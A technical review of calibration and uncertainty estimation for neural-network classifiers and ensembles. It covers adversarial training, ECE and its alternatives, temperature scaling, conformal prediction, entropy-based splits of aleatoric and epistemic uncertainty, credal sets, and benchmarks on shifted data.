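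Softened labels and ensembles don't always combine well. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, the gap was 4.2 points for an ensemble of ordinary networks and 5.1 for an ensemble whose members each used the new label smoothing. Averaging also lowers confidence, so the two together probably lowered it too much. When Qin and colleagues set the targets from the ensemble's averaged predictions instead, the gap was 4.0.

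### Robust networks are less confident and less accurate

Much stronger adversarial training can make a network robust, meaning it stays fairly accurate under attack. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks with normally trained networks of the same designs. The robust networks had much lower confidence in their wrong predictions, even on unaltered images.

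Low confidence in errors is weaker evidence of good calibration than it sounds. A network that is right 90% of the time but always 50% confident has low confidence in its errors, yet it is underconfident by 40 points. Grabinski and colleagues say that the robust networks are not always better calibrated on unaltered images, but they report an average calibration gap on CIFAR-10 of 67 points for ordinary networks and 19 for robust ones. The 67 is hard to believe, because most of the ordinary networks were about 95% accurate, and a network that accurate can be at most 5 points too confident on average.

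*RobustBench* (2020), the public collection that supplied the robust networks, reports more plausible gaps for CIFAR-10 of 4 points for an ordinary network and 21 on average for robust ones. These robust networks were trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, as the fast gradient sign method does. Nearly all of them were underconfident, and temperature scaling reduced the difference between them and the ordinary network but did not remove it. They were also worse than ordinary networks at detecting out-of-distribution images. Networks trained against attacks that limit the total squared change detected these images about as well as ordinary networks, and some were better calibrated before temperature scaling but not after it.

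Adversarial training lowers accuracy substantially. In tests by Grabinski and colleagues on unaltered ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 76.1% accurate, while three robust versions scored between 53.8% and 63.9%. On CIFAR-10, one design was 95.1% accurate in its ordinary version and 89.7% in its robust version. However, a robust network's confidence remains informative under attack. When that CIFAR-10 design was strongly attacked, the chance that a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one was 96% for the robust network and 28% for the ordinary one. On unaltered images, it was 88% for the robust network and 93% for the ordinary one.

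These results are only weak evidence about the 2017 step. *RobustBench* tests its CIFAR-10 networks on changes of up to 3% of the pixel range, three times as large as in 2017, and the best of them were trained on attacks that take many small steps. Training on a single step of 1% should reduce accuracy and confidence less.

Miscalibration can also make a network look more robust than it is. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that some kinds of adversarial training produce extremely overconfident networks whose apparent robustness to attacks drops sharply after temperature scaling. This is likely because their output stays so close to 1 that an attack cannot identify which small changes help. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial training mainly corrects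 overconfidence, so they also train on altered inputs that expose underconfidence.

### Is it worth using now?

Adversarial training is not worth the extra computation for most ensembles. It doubles the training computation, and the same increase could train five more members, which brought a small further gain on ImageNet. Nobody showed in 2017 that adversarial training helps there. Extra members, however, add computation to every prediction, which adversarial training does not. Someone who can run only one network at prediction time can first try temperature scaling, which takes far less computation and cut the CIFAR-10 gap from 2.49 points to 0.80.

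Adversarial training still makes sense if someone may deliberately tamper with the inputs. The changes used in training should then be as large as those expected in an attack, and the network's confidence will probably need correcting on held-out data afterwards.

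## How is calibration measured, and are ensembles calibrated?

Most of the gaps between confidence and accuracy quoted so far, such as the 16.5 points for the 2017 ResNet, are values of the expected calibration error (ECE). Computing ECE involves sorting the predictions on a labelled test set into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point per bin. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, while points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence.

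The ECE condenses the diagram into one number. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|.$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 70 are right. Both bins are off by 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10.

### How the bins change the answer

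If all 200 predictions go into a single bin, the ECE drops to zero, because the average confidence and the overall accuracy are both 75%. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, call this overall agreement global calibration and treat it as the minimum requirement. Splitting a bin never lowers the ECE, so finer bins reveal errors that cancel out in coarser ones.

But very fine bins hold few predictions, so their accuracies are noisy. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions that each have exactly an 80% chance of being right. Its accuracy will typically miss 80% by about 3 points, and with 25 predictions by about 6. Because the ECE adds up absolute values, these misses don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated network will almost always have a positive ECE on a finite test set.

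A low ECE also doesn't mean that the predictions are useful. Like Ann's constant forecast of rain, a CIFAR-10 classifier that gives every label 10% for every image is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero however the bins are chosen.

### Repairs to the ECE

Accurate networks make most of their predictions with confidence close to 1, so most predictions fall in the top bin and the others are nearly empty. Fernandes Machado and colleagues use equal-count bins for their calibration curves, so each bin holds the same number of predictions.

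Debiased estimators of calibration error subtract the error expected from chance. For a bin of $n$ predictions, chance adds about $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})/(n-1)$ to the squared gap between accuracy and confidence. If 76 of 100 predictions at 80% confidence are right, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0018, so the bin provides no evidence of miscalibration.

Other measures do not use bins. The integrated calibration index, which Fernandes Machado and colleagues describe, fits a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence and averages its distance from the diagonal, though one still has to choose how much to smooth. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) lists several alternatives, including an error based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. To compute this error, one sorts the predictions by confidence, keeps a running total of confidence minus correctness, and divides the total's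 largest absolute value by the number of predictions. In the example above, the total reaches −10 after the 60% group and returns to 0 after the 90% group, so the error is 10/200, or 0.05.

The ECE can also miss miscalibration on individual labels, because it uses only the confidence in the predicted label and pools all the labels. Suppose a classifier is always 80% confident but is correct for 70% of the images it labels "cat" and 90% of those it labels "dog". If it predicts both labels equally often, its ECE is zero. A classwise measure, which treats each label separately, would show a gap of 10 points. Full-vector calibration is stricter still. Among all the images that receive probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for three labels, the labels must occur in those proportions. This is hard to check with many labels, because few images receive similar probability vectors.

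One can also average the error over the probabilities of all the labels, but Wu and Gales warn that this can make a model look better calibrated than it is. With 100 labels, nearly all the probabilities are correctly close to zero. Their ensemble of LeNets on CIFAR-100 had an ordinary ECE of 11.6 points and an all-label error of 0.24 points. A classwise version of the ECE gave 16.2 points, though part of that is probably due to chance, since the test set has only 100 images per class.

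Another measure of calibration is the part of a proper score's loss that comes from miscalibration. It can be estimated by recalibrating a network and measuring how much its test loss falls. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) reports a CIFAR-100 experiment in which recalibration with one fitted parameter lowered the average log loss of single networks from 1.17 to 1.07, so at least 0.10 of their loss was calibration error. For an ensemble of the same networks, the loss fell only from 0.782 to 0.770. The estimate misses any calibration error that the chosen correction cannot remove.

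Calibration can improve on one of these measures and worsen on another. When Wu and Gales recalibrated the LeNet ensemble, its ECE fell from 11.6 to 2.2 points, but an error measure that compares predictions in pairs, without bins, rose by almost a fifth.

None of the alternatives has replaced the ECE, which researchers still commonly compute with 15 equal-width bins in 2026. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the ECE is sensitive to bin size and recommend judging a method on several metrics. A sensible minimum is a reliability diagram, the ECE with its binning stated, and either log loss or the Brier score. A classifier cannot make either of those two scores low by always reporting the base rate.

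### What one temperature can correct

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw scores by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the classes, and one below 1 concentrates it on the highest-scoring class. For example, if the scores for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, the probability of "cat" is 67% at $T = 1$ and 51% at $T = 2$. To choose $T$, the designer runs the trained network on fresh labelled examples and picks the value with the lowest log loss, without changing the weights.

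Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea back to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. They show that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so any standard optimizer can find the minimum. The method doesn't require the raw scores, because raising the probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same result. It is therefore easy to apply to an ensemble's averaged probabilities.

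In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was the simplest correction for miscalibration and often the most effective. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* repeated that judgment in October 2026.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the scores with this property. But it moves all the confidences in the same direction. In the example with 200 predictions, the 90% group is overconfident and the 60% group is underconfident. If there are two labels, the best temperature is about 1.42, which changes the confidences to 82% and 57%. The ECE falls from 10 points to 7.7, but the 60% group becomes more underconfident.

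More flexible corrections can treat such groups differently. Matrix scaling multiplies the list of scores by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant to each result. It requires fitting 10,100 numbers for 100 labels and can change the predicted labels. It overfits easily, although careful regularization can make it competitive with temperature scaling, according to Mattei and Loureiro. Wu and Gales used a simpler correction, fitting a separate temperature for each of six confidence ranges. This lowered the ECE of a Wide ResNet ensemble to 1.2 points, from 1.8 with a single temperature.

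Fitting even a single temperature can fail when the calibration set is small. If the network labels every example in the set correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so fitting pushes every prediction toward certainty. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1. A temperature that works on familiar data may also fail on shifted data.

### A guarantee about sets of labels

Conformal prediction instead outputs a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. In a simple version, the designer takes 99 fresh labelled examples, scores each by 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label, and notes the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than that. The method works with any network, however badly calibrated, but a poor network produces larger sets. As Gillis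 and Trappenberg note, the guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new input could equally well have been one of the calibration examples, so it can fail under distribution shift. It also holds only on average over all inputs. For example, if easy and hard images are equally common, sets that contain the right label for every easy image but only 80% of the hard ones still meet the 90% guarantee.

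### Why averaging lowers confidence

An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members. The two are equal when all the members favour the same label, and otherwise the ensemble's is lower. For example, if one member gives three labels 80%, 10% and 10% and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%, the averages are 45%, 45% and 10%, so the ensemble's confidence is 45% while each member's is 80%. Averaging also usually raises accuracy. Lower confidence and higher accuracy both improve calibration if the members are overconfident, but not if they are already calibrated.

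Suppose two networks classify X-rays as healthy or ill, with both conditions equally common. Each network relies on a different sign that points to the right answer 80% of the time, and the errors of the two signs are independent. Each network is always 80% confident, so it is perfectly calibrated. The networks agree on 68% of the X-rays and are right on 94% of those, but their average confidence there is only 80%. On the rest they disagree, and their predictions average to 50%. Overall, the ensemble is right on 80% of the X-rays, with an average confidence of 70%.

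Rahaman and Thiery derive a general formula for yes-or-no predictions. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of "yes" and $Y$ the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, and define

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right].$$

This is the actual squared error minus the squared error one would expect if the predicted probabilities were true. It is zero for a calibrated model, and negative values indicate underconfidence. For the averaged probability $\bar{p}$,

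$$D(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D(p_m) - 2\,\mathbb{E}[V],$$

where $V$ is the variance of the members' probabilities for an input. In the X-ray example, the members are calibrated and the average variance is 0.029, so $D(\bar{p})$ is −0.058. Averaging also lowers the squared error by exactly $\mathbb{E}[V]$, so the disagreement that improves an ensemble's Brier score is what makes calibrated members underconfident as a group.

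Wu and Gales reach a similar conclusion for any number of labels. If the members' average confidence matches their average accuracy, and the ensemble's does too, then the ensemble can't be more accurate than its average member. So if the members are calibrated in this sense and the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, the ensemble must be underconfident.

### Calibrated members, miscalibrated ensemble

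Rahaman and Thiery saw this on CIFAR-100, using the full training set. The ECE is in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
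| Ensemble, temperature-scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The ordinary networks were overconfident, and averaging reduced their ECE. Scaling each network before averaging made the individual networks well calibrated but more than doubled the ensemble's ECE. Still, the ensemble of scaled networks had a much better log loss and Brier score than any of the single networks on average, because it was more accurate.

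A larger ensemble can be worse calibrated. With mixup and only 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the ECE was 7.3 points for one network, 12.4 for four and 13.9 for fifteen. The Brier score still improved, from 0.464 for one network to 0.432 for fifteen. With MC dropout and mixup on CIFAR-100, averaging also raised the ECE, from 4.9 to 9.1 points.

Ensembles of ordinary networks trained on plenty of data often need little correction. Wu and Gales built ten-member ensembles of three modern designs on CIFAR-100, which had ECEs between 1.6 and 3.2 points without scaling. This fits the good reputation of deep ensembles, which is based largely on tests with overconfident members.

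### The clash with data augmentation

Mixup makes single networks less overconfident, and averaging the predictions of several networks also reduces overconfidence. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested the two together on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mixup made the ensembles more accurate but worse calibrated, whether they were deep ensembles, MC dropout or BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights to save memory and computation. Label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles, especially when the smoothing was strong. Both techniques soften the training labels, which lowers the networks' confidence, and averaging lowers it further.

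To reduce this problem, they apply mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident, which they identify after each pass through the training data by comparing confidence with accuracy on held-out images. Cats and dogs received mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and cars and ships in less than 10%. For BatchEnsemble on CIFAR, selective mixup cut the ECE to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup, while accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. On ImageNet, ordinary mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%, and the selective version lowered it to 1.5%.

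Augmentation does not always harm calibration. Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, gave each ensemble member a different augmentation, mixed in some unaltered images, and improved both calibration and accuracy.

### An ensemble that was 99% accurate and 75% confident

In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) trained an ensemble of ten small networks to recognise four types of bone marrow cell from gene activity. The ensemble was 99% accurate, but its average confidence was 75%, which gave an ECE of 0.24. A Bayesian neural network was equally accurate and had an ECE of 0.004. The ensembles trained to predict which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA or RNA had lower ECEs, between 0.016 and 0.034.

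Saran and colleagues attribute the low confidence to disagreement among members on cells that they all classify correctly, but that can't be the whole explanation. When all the members favour the same label, the ensemble's confidence equals their average confidence, so the members must have been about 75% confident on average. Averaging therefore did not create the underconfidence. The case still shows that an ensemble shouldn't be assumed to be calibrated, and checking the members separately would show where the problem lies.

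### Scale after averaging

Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' probabilities first and then fitting one temperature to the result. In their tests, applying a shared temperature to all the members before averaging worked about equally well when the temperature was chosen by the ensemble's loss. This left the individual members slightly overconfident, which offset the effect of averaging. The temperature needs to suit the ensemble's output. Wu and Gales found only small differences between scaling before and after averaging, probably because they took the ensemble's error into account when choosing the members' temperatures.

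Another advantage of scaling after averaging is that it can't change the ensemble's predicted label, whereas scaling the members separately can, because it alters how much each member influences the average.

The temperature should minimize a proper score, not the ECE. Wu and Gales chose the temperature that minimized the ECE. For one DenseNet ensemble, this lowered the ECE from 2.5 to 1.8 points but raised the log loss from 0.670 to 0.685.

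In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for the ensemble was below 1, so the averaged predictions needed sharpening. Requiring a temperature of at least 1, the safeguard for small calibration sets, would prevent this correction. A better precaution is to hold out enough labelled data. With 50 held-out images, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a 30-member CIFAR-10 ensemble from 13.9 points to 3.3 on average, but the result had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across different choices of the 50 images.

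## How are noise and ignorance told apart in an ensemble's output?

The predictions in two ensembles can both average to a 50% chance of rain for different reasons. In one, every member predicts 50%, which indicates noise. In the other, half of the members predict 99% and the rest predict 1%, which indicates ignorance. For numerical predictions, the ensemble's variance splits into a part for noise and a part for ignorance. For classifiers, the usual formula splits the entropy instead.

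### Splitting the entropy

Let $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ be the entropy of a prediction. The total uncertainty of an ensemble is the entropy of its averaged prediction $\bar{p}$. Because $\bar{p}_k$ is the average of the members' probabilities $p_{m,k}$,

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k} \log \bar{p}_k.$$

Replacing $\log \bar{p}_k$ with $\log p_{m,k} - \log(p_{m,k}/\bar{p}_k)$ gives

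$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k} \log \frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar{p}_k}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' predictions. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) justifies this on the grounds that fixing a single model removes all epistemic uncertainty, so the entropy of its prediction must be aleatoric. Because we don't know which model is right, we average this entropy over the members.

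The epistemic part, known as the mutual information, is the average KL divergence of each member's prediction from the ensemble's average prediction. Suppose someone picks a member at random and draws a label from its predicted probabilities. The mutual information measures how much, on average, one could learn from the label about which member was picked. It is zero if all the members make the same prediction.

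| Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 99/1, half 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

### A split for every proper scoring rule

Hofman and colleagues show that every proper scoring rule yields its own version of the split. Suppose that one member, nobody knows which, has the true probabilities. The total uncertainty is the expected loss of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the loss that would remain if someone revealed which member was right, and the epistemic part is the saving. In terms of the rule's entropy $e$ and divergence $d$,

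$$e(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m e(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m d(\bar{p}, p_m).$$

This holds because the expected loss of a fixed prediction is linear in the true probabilities, so averaging the loss over the members gives the same result as computing it once with their average prediction as the true probabilities. In the table, the aleatoric and epistemic entries are averages over the members, and $k^*$ is the label the ensemble favours.

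| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $-\sum_k \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k$ | $-\sum_k p_{m,k} \log p_{m,k}$ | $\sum_k p_{m,k} \log (p_{m,k}/\bar{p}_k)$ |
| Brier | $1 - \sum_k \bar{p}_k^2$ | $1 - \sum_k p_{m,k}^2$ | $\sum_k (p_{m,k} - \bar{p}_k)^2$ |
| Zero-one | $1 - \max_k \bar{p}_k$ | $1 - \max_k p_{m,k}$ | $\max_k p_{m,k} - p_{m,k^*}$ |

For the ensemble whose members are split between predictions of 99/1 and 1/99, the Brier version gives a total uncertainty of 0.50, of which 0.02 is aleatoric and 0.48 epistemic. The epistemic part is the variance among the members' predictions, which is also the amount by which averaging them lowers the Brier score. The zero-one version also gives a total of 0.50, with 0.01 aleatoric and 0.49 epistemic.

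The versions differ more when the members favour the same label with different confidence. If two members give "cat" probabilities of 95% and 55%, the epistemic part is 0.119 for log loss and 0.08 for the Brier score. It is zero for zero-one loss, because that version is above zero only when members disagree about the most probable label.

### Which version suits which task?

Epistemic uncertainty is hard to calibrate objectively because it depends on the choice of prior, as *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out. Researchers therefore judge the measures by how useful they are. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compared the three versions on three tasks.

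In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer when it is too uncertain. The best policy is provably to reject the inputs with the highest expected loss first. Total uncertainty is the ensemble's estimate of that loss, so it should be computed with the loss used to grade the task, and it doesn't need to be split into noise and ignorance. This was tested with a random forest of 20 shallow trees on a dataset of forest types. The table shows the loss on the remaining predictions, averaged over all rejection rates.

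| Task loss | Rejecting by log total | By Brier total | By zero-one total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |

Matching the measure to the task clearly helped only for zero-one loss. In the other rows, a different measure did equally well, given the variation between runs. Rejecting inputs by epistemic uncertainty alone was worse, and its best zero-one loss was 0.233. The three measures of total uncertainty rank inputs identically when there are only two labels. They also differed little on CIFAR-10, where most of the uncertainty is between a few labels.

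To test out-of-distribution detection, Hofman and colleagues trained an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and computed its epistemic uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image has higher epistemic uncertainty than a random familiar one.

| Unfamiliar images | Log (mutual information) | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
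| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information did best in every test, whether the method was an ensemble, MC dropout or a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one network's trained weights. Its AUROC was at most 0.01 higher than the Brier version's for the ensemble, but the gap was sometimes much larger for the other two methods. For a network trained on ImageNet and run with dropout, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.969 for mutual information and 0.580 for the Brier version. These tests compared only epistemic measures, so they do not show that splitting the uncertainty works better than using the total.

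Active learning means choosing which examples a person should label next. For this task, Hofman and colleagues used MC dropout instead of an ensemble. On MNIST, they started with 100 labelled images and added the 100 with the highest epistemic uncertainty in each of 50 rounds. The zero-one version needed the fewest labels for a given accuracy, both on MNIST and on several sets of medical images. They attribute this to the fact that it ignores how confident the models are, since asking a person to label an image adds little if all the plausible models already agree on the label.

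### Properties that the entropy split lacks

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, listed properties that uncertainty measures should have and found that the entropy split lacks several. Their main objection is that mutual information, the epistemic part of the split, is not at its maximum under complete ignorance. When every probability of rain from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, mutual information is only 0.193, and the aleatoric part is 0.500. Mutual information peaks at 0.693 when half of the members are certain of rain and half are certain of dry weather, even though such an ensemble gives no weight to any probability in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance.

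Another proposed requirement is that equal gaps between members' predictions should count as equal disagreement, wherever they occur. Mutual information is 0.020 for two members that predict 40% and 60%, but 0.042 for two that predict 75% and 95%. The Brier version gives 0.02 for both pairs. It is debatable whether mutual information's unequal values are a flaw, since going from 95% to 75% makes the other outcome five times as probable.

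Mutual information rises when the members' predictions spread out around a fixed average. Entropy is concave, so the spread lowers the members' average entropy, while the total, which is the entropy of the average prediction, stays the same. The difference between the two is mutual information, the epistemic part. One of the objections, from Wimmer and colleagues, is that mutual information can fall in this case, but the average changes in their example. Hofman and two colleagues, all of whom were among the critics, later stated the result for strictly proper scores in general.

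The aleatoric estimate is harder to defend because it averages the entropies of models that may all be wrong, so it can be above or below the true noise level. Wimmer and colleagues trained ten-member deep ensembles on between 1% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the images did not change. When they showed random polygons to an ensemble trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, both estimates rose, not just the epistemic one.

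The split also depends on the model. Giving each member more capacity considerably lowered the aleatoric estimate, probably because larger networks fit the training labels more closely and make more confident predictions.

Treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty causes another problem before a model has seen any data. Total and epistemic uncertainty should then both be at their maximum. If the two maximums are equal, aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even when the outcome is a fair coin flip. Wimmer and colleagues therefore suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

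Ensemble size also limits the mutual information, which can't exceed $\log M$ for $M$ members. With five members the limit is 1.61 nats, while the total uncertainty over 1,000 labels can reach 6.91 nats.

### Two estimates that rise together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, computed both parts of the entropy split on ImageNet with twelve methods, including deep ensembles and MC dropout. The rank correlation between the two parts was 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means both parts rank the images in the same order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training set, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

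The softmax may explain part of the rest. Suppose two members have raw scores of −0.5 and 0.5 on a yes-or-no question. Their probabilities are 38% and 62%, and the mutual information is 0.030. If the scores are 3.5 and 4.5, the probabilities are 97% and 99%, and the mutual information is 0.002. The same difference in scores produces about 14 times as much mutual information when the members are unsure.

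Mucsányi and colleagues reduced the correlation between the noise and ignorance estimates to 0.15 by using a different method for each. They measured noise with the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions and ignorance with a Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting mildly corrupted photographs, but they had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and it was no longer the best at the next severity level.

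A low correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates doesn't make either one accurate. When the aleatoric estimates were checked against disagreement among human labellers, nearly all the methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. The networks had trained on a large dataset until they converged, so the two estimates might separate better after training on little data, when more ignorance remains.

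These results are discouraging for a user deciding whether to collect more data, because high mutual information often means only that the image is hard to classify. The safest test is to label a small batch of such images and see whether accuracy improves.

### Comparing the members with each other

Mutual information compares each member with the average, which may resemble none of them. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proposes comparing the members with each other instead, since any of them could be right:

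$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \text{KL}(p_i \parallel p_j).$$

This pairwise measure is never smaller than the mutual information and has no upper limit. For the ensemble divided between 99/1 and 1/99, it is 2.25. If the members move to 99.9/0.1 and 0.1/99.9, it rises to 3.45, while the mutual information rises only from 0.637 to 0.685. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a single probability close to zero can dominate the result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both members of a pair with their midpoint, but it is less sensitive to disagreement.

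Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, respond to the criticism by stating what each measure assumes. Each measure depends on which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the unknown truth. A single network, the average or every member in turn can fill either role, which gives nine measures. The usual split assumes that a random member makes the prediction and that the average is the truth.

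A deep ensemble, however, predicts with the average of its members. If the average makes the prediction and each member in turn is treated as the truth, the divided ensemble has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.693 and an epistemic uncertainty of 1.614, compared with 0.056 and 0.637 under the usual split. Schweighofer and colleagues accept this result because they define aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the model that makes the prediction. In their tests on familiar data, measures matched to that model worked best. The definition is consistent, but users can no longer judge from the aleatoric estimate whether more data would help.

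### Sets of probabilities

Another proposal is to use a credal set, which contains all the probability distributions considered possible, without weighting them by plausibility. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* that such sets can represent ignorance better than a uniform distribution. For a coin of unknown bias, the credal set contains every chance of heads from 0 to 1, while for a coin known to be fair it contains only 0.5.

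One measure of epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the credal set minus the lowest. It is 0.693 for the unknown coin and 0 for the fair one, so complete ignorance gets the maximum value, as Wimmer and colleagues required. But Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that measures obtained by subtraction violate most of the other desirable properties, and that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to separate noise from ignorance for credal sets.

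A credal set also doesn't reflect how many members make each prediction. If nine members predict 50% and one predicts 99%, the set from 50% to 99% has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.637, the same as for the evenly divided ensemble, but the mutual information is only 0.059.

In *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues train each network to output a lower and an upper probability for every label, then combine the resulting sets of probabilities. The training loss simulates a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. These ensembles had a higher AUROC than ordinary deep ensembles in all five out-of-distribution comparisons. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.966 against 0.896 on SVHN, but only 0.881 against 0.869 on Tiny-ImageNet. The credal ensembles were also more accurate and had a lower expected calibration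 error. Because both the output and the training loss changed, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from using sets. Gillis and Trappenberg note that tests in other fields are still scarce.

The credal wrapper, another method by Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, computes a credal set from the predictions of an ordinary ensemble, so it needs no special training. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that such a set still reflects only disagreement caused by random starts. If all the members learned the same mistake, the set will be narrow and wrong.

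## How well do the estimates hold up on shifted and unfamiliar data?

Shifted data, such as blurred photographs, keep their labels, so researchers can track accuracy, the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE) as the shift increases. Out-of-distribution inputs often have no correct label, so accuracy and calibration don't apply. Researchers can instead test whether the model is more uncertain about these inputs than about ordinary test images, as measured by lower confidence, higher entropy or more disagreement among ensemble members.

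### The 2019 benchmark of shifted data

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) tested ensembles on unfamiliar inputs, but not on familiar inputs that were gradually degraded. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made what was, to their knowledge, the first large comparison of this kind. They tested seven methods: an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, MC dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, a Bayesian network with a learned distribution over its weights, and two variants that needed less computation because they applied dropout or the Bayesian treatment only to the last layer.

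The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments used test images damaged in 16 ways, such as by blurring or added noise, each at five levels of severity. The table summarizes the results on the 80 damaged test sets for each dataset. Brier scores are summed over the labels, and the table gives their medians across the test sets. ECE is in percentage points, and a quarter of the test sets had an ECE above the upper quartile.

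| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 0.733 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 0.726 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 0.723 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| MC dropout | 0.349 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 0.754 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
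| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 0.667 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift became more severe. The ensembles had the best Brier scores, but they were better calibrated than the other methods only under larger shifts. On CIFAR-10, the lower quartile of expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.1 points for the ensemble and about 2 for both temperature scaling and MC dropout. The ensembles probably did better under larger shifts because averaging lowers confidence, which helps most when the members are badly overconfident. The ensemble's ECE still exceeded 11 points on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test sets.

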